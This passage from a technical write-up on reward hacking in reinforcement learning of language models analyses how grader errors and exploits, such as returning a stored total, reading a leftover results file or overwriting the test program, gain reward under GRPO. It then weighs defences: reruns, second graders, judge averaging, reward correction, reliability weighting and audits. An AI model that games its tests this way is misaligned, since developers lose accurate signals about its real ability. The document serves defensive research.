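| Two passes required | 90% | 0.25% | 4% | 100% |
| Three passes required | 86% | 0.01% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Two passes out of three | 99% | 0.7% | 10% | 100% |
| One pass out of two | 99.75% | 9.75% | 36% | 100% |

Taking the majority of three runs lowers both error rates, but every rollout then needs at least two runs. It also rejects the function with the missing lock less often than requiring a second pass does.

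No rule in the table stops the function that returns the stored total. Requiring two passes widens its lead over correct code from 5 to 10 percentage points. Rejecting more correct work can also make hacking start sooner, because honest solutions earn reward less often. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on LeetCode problems and let them overwrite the program that tested their code. The more tightly the researchers limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, the sooner hacking took over.

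The calculation also depends on the errors being independent. For the exploit that relied on a leftover results file, two independent gradings would raise the average wait for a first reward from 39 steps to about 780. But if the second grading runs on the same disk, it finds the same file, and the wait stays at 39 steps. The second grading therefore needs a fresh container, preferably on another machine. If it hits a sandbox fault, the trainer should repeat it rather than count it as a failed test.

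### Averaging a judge's scores

For a judge that gives numerical scores, the trainer can average several calls. If the calls have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and any two have a correlation of $\rho$ in their errors, the average of $n$ calls has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging four judge calls with independent errors halves the noise but costs four times as much. Yagubyan measured noise with a standard deviation of 0.60 points, which four such calls would reduce to 0.30. If the quality of the answers in a group also has a standard deviation of 0.30, noise then accounts for half of the variance in their scores instead of 80%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 between calls, averaging four calls reduces the noise by only 21%.

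Averaging repeated calls to one judge doesn't remove its bias. If the judge always adds a point for confident wording, the average will be a point too high for those answers. Using different judges helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges count as about two independent votes. If they counted as exactly two, averaging all nine would reduce the noise by 29%, compared with 67% if the judges were independent.

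Because GRPO standardises the scores, averaging helps only in groups that contain some real difference in quality.

If the grader applies a pass mark, averaging several scores before applying it can remove much of the reward for an erratic style. In the earlier example, answers with an average score of 7 and a standard deviation of 2 reached a pass mark of 9 on 16% of gradings. If the score were the average of four independent calls, about 2% would reach it.

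The effect of averaging is harder to predict when errors are lopsided. The sweeping essay that scored 9 on four readings out of five and 4 on the other had an expected advantage of +1.59. If the judge reads it four times and the scores are averaged, a single 4 pulls the average below 8, and the expected advantage shrinks and changes sign, to −0.48.

### Requiring two graders to agree

Adding a second grader can catch errors that rerunning the first cannot. For example, a judge that reads the code may flag a function that returns 4812 without opening a file, even though the tests pass every time.

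If the trainer requires both graders to accept a rollout, the combined false-positive rate is the first grader's rate multiplied by the share of its mistakes that the second grader also accepts. That share equals the second grader's ordinary false-positive rate only if their errors are independent. Budianu and Bejar, in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, give a formula for correlated errors, where $p$ and $q$ are the two false-positive rates and $\rho$ measures the correlation:

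$$p_{\text{both}}=\rho p+(1-\rho)pq$$

When work must pass two graders that each have a 5% false positive rate, the combined false positive rate is 0.25% if their errors are independent, 2.6% if the correlation $\rho$ between their errors is 0.5, and 5% if $\rho$ is 1. False negatives increase because either grader can reject correct work.

Budianu and Bejar, two Stanford students, replayed saved solutions to arithmetic puzzles and flipped some of the rewards at random. They studied MaxRL, a training method that gives rare successes even more weight than GRPO does. Up to 42% of the weight in its updates went to false positives. Requiring a simulated judge with a 10% error rate to agree cut that weight by a factor of about seven. A real judge, which accepted about a quarter of wrong answers, cut it by a factor of about 2.5. But the flips were random, so they didn't depend on how persuasive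 an answer was, and the two graders' errors were independent by design. The replay also didn't train a model, which might have learned to fool both graders at once.

Wu and Tang trained with a judge as a second check. A Claude model assessed whether each rollout appeared to exploit the grader, and the trainer penalised those that did. The hacking rate after training fell from 99.9% to 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 23.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. Phi-4-mini's honest success rate on LeetCode rose from 1.2% to 8.1%, still below the 15.2% it reached when trained without access to the tests. Where no exploit was available, the penalty lowered honest success only slightly, from 15.2% to 15.0% for Phi-4-mini and from 6.8% to 6.7% for Llama.

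A small penalty may have no effect after standardisation. If an exploit is the only success in a group of eight, cutting its reward from 1 to 0.5 still leaves it with an advantage of +2.65. The penalty has to bring the exploit's reward down at least to the level of the honest failures. Wu and Tang also argue that the trainer must apply the penalty before computing the group's mean and standard deviation.

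Another of their experiments fits this reasoning. They measured how strongly the model's activations resembled those for taking shortcuts, and reduced the reward of any rollout that scored above its group's average. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 84.0% at a penalty strength of 1, which always left a successful hack with some positive reward, and 24.9% at a strength of 2, which made that reward negative.

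### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If a developer knows a grader's error rates, the trainer can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use what they call a backward correction:

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the grader's reward of 0 or 1, $\rho_0$ is the false-positive rate and $\rho_1$ is the false-negative rate. The denominator is Youden's index. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, a pass becomes 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 and a failure becomes −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. A correct attempt passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong attempt passes 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.

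Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the group's mean removes the shift and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the change of scale. If two of eight rollouts pass, each of those two gets an advantage of +1.73 with or without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore subtract the average of the other rollouts' corrected rewards and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number.

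When the error rates are the same for every task, the correction just multiplies the reward signal by 1 / 0.7 = 1.43. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, but otherwise resembles a higher learning rate. The correction changes the balance between tasks only if their error rates differ. It also omits ordinary GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so an improvement over ordinary GRPO may come partly from that.

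The forward variant needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho_1$. It multiplies each rollout's log-probability gradient by $\rho_1$ after a pass and by $\rho_1-1$ after a failure. With the same rates, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. Correct rollouts get an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong rollouts get 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Correct rollouts become more likely because the update makes wrong ones less likely.

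The forward correction also affects groups without a success, which GRPO ignores, by giving all eight failures a weight of −0.8. A lone success gets +0.2, compared with +2.65 under GRPO. The average update direction over many groups is still the one the noisy rewards would give, because the method in effect replaces the group's mean with a fixed baseline of 0.8.

### How well reward correction works

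Both of Cai and colleagues' corrections came close to the results of error-free training on six mathematics benchmarks, with artificial error rates of 0.1 and 0.2. Training without correction also damaged unrelated abilities. It cut Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on school science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%, whereas accuracy stayed at about 74% with either correction.

They also trained with a real rule-based checker, which often rejects correct answers written in an unexpected format. A small LLM judge reviewed a random 10% of the rejected answers and could overturn the rejections. The forward correction used these reviews to estimate the false-negative rate as training went on. The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks.

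| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% | 41.1% | 15.9% | 50.8% |
| LLM judge alone | 27.0% | 29.6% | 8.7% | 49.6% |
| Checker with reviews | 30.1% | 39.3% | 14.1% | 51.2% |
| Checker with reviews and forward correction | 33.7% | 43.1% | 17.3% | 53.2% |

The reviews alone lowered accuracy for three of the four models, possibly because a review can turn a correct rejection into a false positive. Accepting an answer when either grader approves it exposes training to false positives from both graders. A lenient judge would also make the estimated false-negative rate too high.

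El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected for them. Accuracy improved by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with artificial noise and the correction did better than with error-free rewards, which suggests the correction does more than remove errors. Gupta and Joshi add that this set-up left out clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the model. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the results without the correction by about 6 points, so some of the damage attributed to noise may have come from the missing clipping.

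Neither correction can remove the incentive for an exploit that has its own error rate. With the rates above, the stored total passes every time and gets a corrected reward of 1.29, while correct code averages 1 and the function with the missing lock averages 0.14. Applying one formula to all rollouts widens the gaps between these rewards but can't change their order. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains when errors depend on an answer's content, and they recommend repairing the grader as well.

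Their tests did include one grader whose errors depended on format, rejecting 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Average accuracy was 17.6% without correction, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. However, the grader wrongly accepted 20% of incorrect answers in every format, so the model had no exploit to learn.

A correction can also become outdated during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The developer would have to keep estimating the grader's error rates on new rollouts, using labels from a different source.

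### Limiting how much one reward can change the model

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation shrinks a lone success's advantage but not its weight relative to the failures, so an exploit that passes more often than the average rollout still has a positive expected advantage. It also slows honest learning on hard tasks. In a group of eight rollouts with one success, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 66% of the total for an evenly split group in GRPO, and 44% without the division.

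When honest solutions are common, a false positive has less effect on their advantages in a larger group. In the first coding example, one false positive cut each real success's advantage from 1.73 to 1.29, but in a group of 32 with the same pass rate the advantage would fall only to 1.60. However, Deng and colleagues sometimes saw reward hacking start earlier with more rollouts per problem.

Budianu and Bejar gave less weight to groups with few successes early in training. With groups of 16, a group with one success started at 1/256 of its normal weight. With 10% of rewards flipped, this was the only one of their four changes that improved both the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt and the share solved at least once in 32 attempts. They ran each setting once, so the evidence is weak. The method also discards most of what a model could learn from its first real solution to a hard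 task.

Another of their changes discarded the passing attempt that the model had been least likely to write, because they thought it was probably a false positive. First-attempt accuracy rose from 29.8% to 47.0%, but the share of puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 74% to 70%. They attribute this drop to discarding correct but unusual solutions.

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a second score to estimate how reliable each reward is. If the training score is much higher than the second score, the rollout's reliability falls from 1 towards 0. In the paper's medical experiment, a difference of 0.16 between the scores had no effect, but one of 0.2 reduced reliability to 0.49, and one of 0.3 reduced it to 0.07.

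The table shows a group of eight rollouts in which the only high score goes to a suspicious rollout with a reliability of 0.1. The trainer accounts for reliability before calculating the group's baseline reward. If it only multiplied the suspicious rollout's advantage by 0.1 afterwards, the other seven would be left with negative advantages that they don't deserve.

| Method | Suspicious rollout | Each of the other seven |
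|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| GRPO, then multiply by reliability | +0.26 | −0.38 |
| Reliability-weighted mean and standard deviation | +0.84 | −0.12 |
| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.10 in size | at most 0.014 in size |

In the medical experiment, one judge supplied the reward by grading answers against a detailed list of criteria, and another supplied the second score without seeing the list. A third judge, not used in training, gave the final model an average score of 0.317, compared with 0.271 after ordinary GRPO. The share of criteria credited by the training judge but not by the third judge fell from 24.6% to 22.0%, a modest improvement that left most of the unsupported credit in place.

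In the other experiment, the exploit came from passing a model's token IDs directly to a reward model with a different vocabulary. Ordinary GRPO drove up the faulty score until responses reached the length limit. With STAR-GRPO, the score from properly converted text rose from 3.1 to 4.9. But the STAR-GRPO run also used that score as its reward, so much of the protection may have come from replacing the faulty score.

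STAR-GRPO doubles the number of scoring calls. Tian and colleagues prove that it can't detect an exploit that raises both scores equally. It also reduces the influence of good answers that only the training judge scores highly. In the medical experiment, typical reliability was between 0.7 and 0.9, and the trainer sometimes skipped up to about 11% of groups. A random high score from a flaky judge should also lose influence if the second score does not share the error, but both experiments involved exploits that worked repeatedly.

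### Auditing lone successes and changes in variance

Lone successes within a group are worth reading first, because they have large advantages and many come from hard tasks. Reading all of them is rarely practical. If a trainer collects 64 groups of eight attempts per step and the model solves each task 5% of the time, about 18 groups per step contain exactly one success.

Rerunning the tests reduces the number of rollouts a reviewer has to read. In the leftover-file example, about 700 lone successes would accumulate in the 39 steps before the exploit's first reward. If nearly all of them are correct and correct code fails a rerun 5% of the time, about 35 will fail. The exploit fails an independent rerun 95% of the time, so a reviewer who reads those 35 will probably find it. The reviewer should read each rollout's commands and file access as well as its final code.

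A reliable exploit would pass the rerun, so the reviewer also needs to check a random sample of the confirmed successes. If the reviewer finds no exploits in a sample of 60, almost 5% of the confirmed successes could still be exploits.

The variance of rewards within a group can also be a warning sign of an exploit. It is zero when every rollout fails and 0.11 when one rollout in a group of eight passes. If an exploit spreads through the group, the variance peaks at 0.25 when half of the rollouts pass, then returns to zero as the rest start passing. The developer has to track the raw rewards, because standardised advantages have the same variance in every group with unequal rewards.

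Learning the task without reward hacking produces the same rise and fall, so the alarm should prompt an inspection rather than stop the run automatically. If an LLM judge assigns the rewards, the developer can regrade a fixed set of saved answers at the same time. If the scores for those answers have also become more variable, the judge or its server has probably changed. If only the new rollouts vary more, the model's behaviour is the more likely cause.

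### An order of work for a limited budget

1. Repair flaky tests and sandbox faults, and close every exploit that passes reliably. This step has the strongest experimental support, from Egashira and colleagues' comparison of random and systematic errors.
2. Rerun passing rollouts in fresh containers, starting with lone successes. This rests on probability calculations, and its effect on reward hacking still needs a training experiment.
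3. Check passes with a different type of grader. Wu and Tang's training results support using a judge to penalise exploits, while the support for requiring agreement comes from Budianu and Bejar's replayed rollouts.
4. Read the lone successes on which the reruns or graders disagree, plus a random sample of the others. Moya and colleagues' experiment with true labels supports checking a share of the accepted answers. Choosing lone successes first and watching for changes in variance rest on reasoning.
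5. Average several judge calls if repeated scoring shows that noise is large compared with the differences between answers. The reduction in noise is standard statistics, but its effect on the onset of hacking is unknown.
6. Limit the influence of doubtful rewards. STAR-GRPO has experimental support against two repeatable exploits. For random errors that reward an exploit, the case for it, and for leaving out the division by the standard deviation, rests on reasoning.
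7. Apply backward or forward correction if the remaining errors are mostly random and someone can keep measuring their rates. Experiments in mathematics, and to a lesser extent coding, support it for that purpose, but it cannot make an exploit that passes more often than correct work less rewarding than that work.
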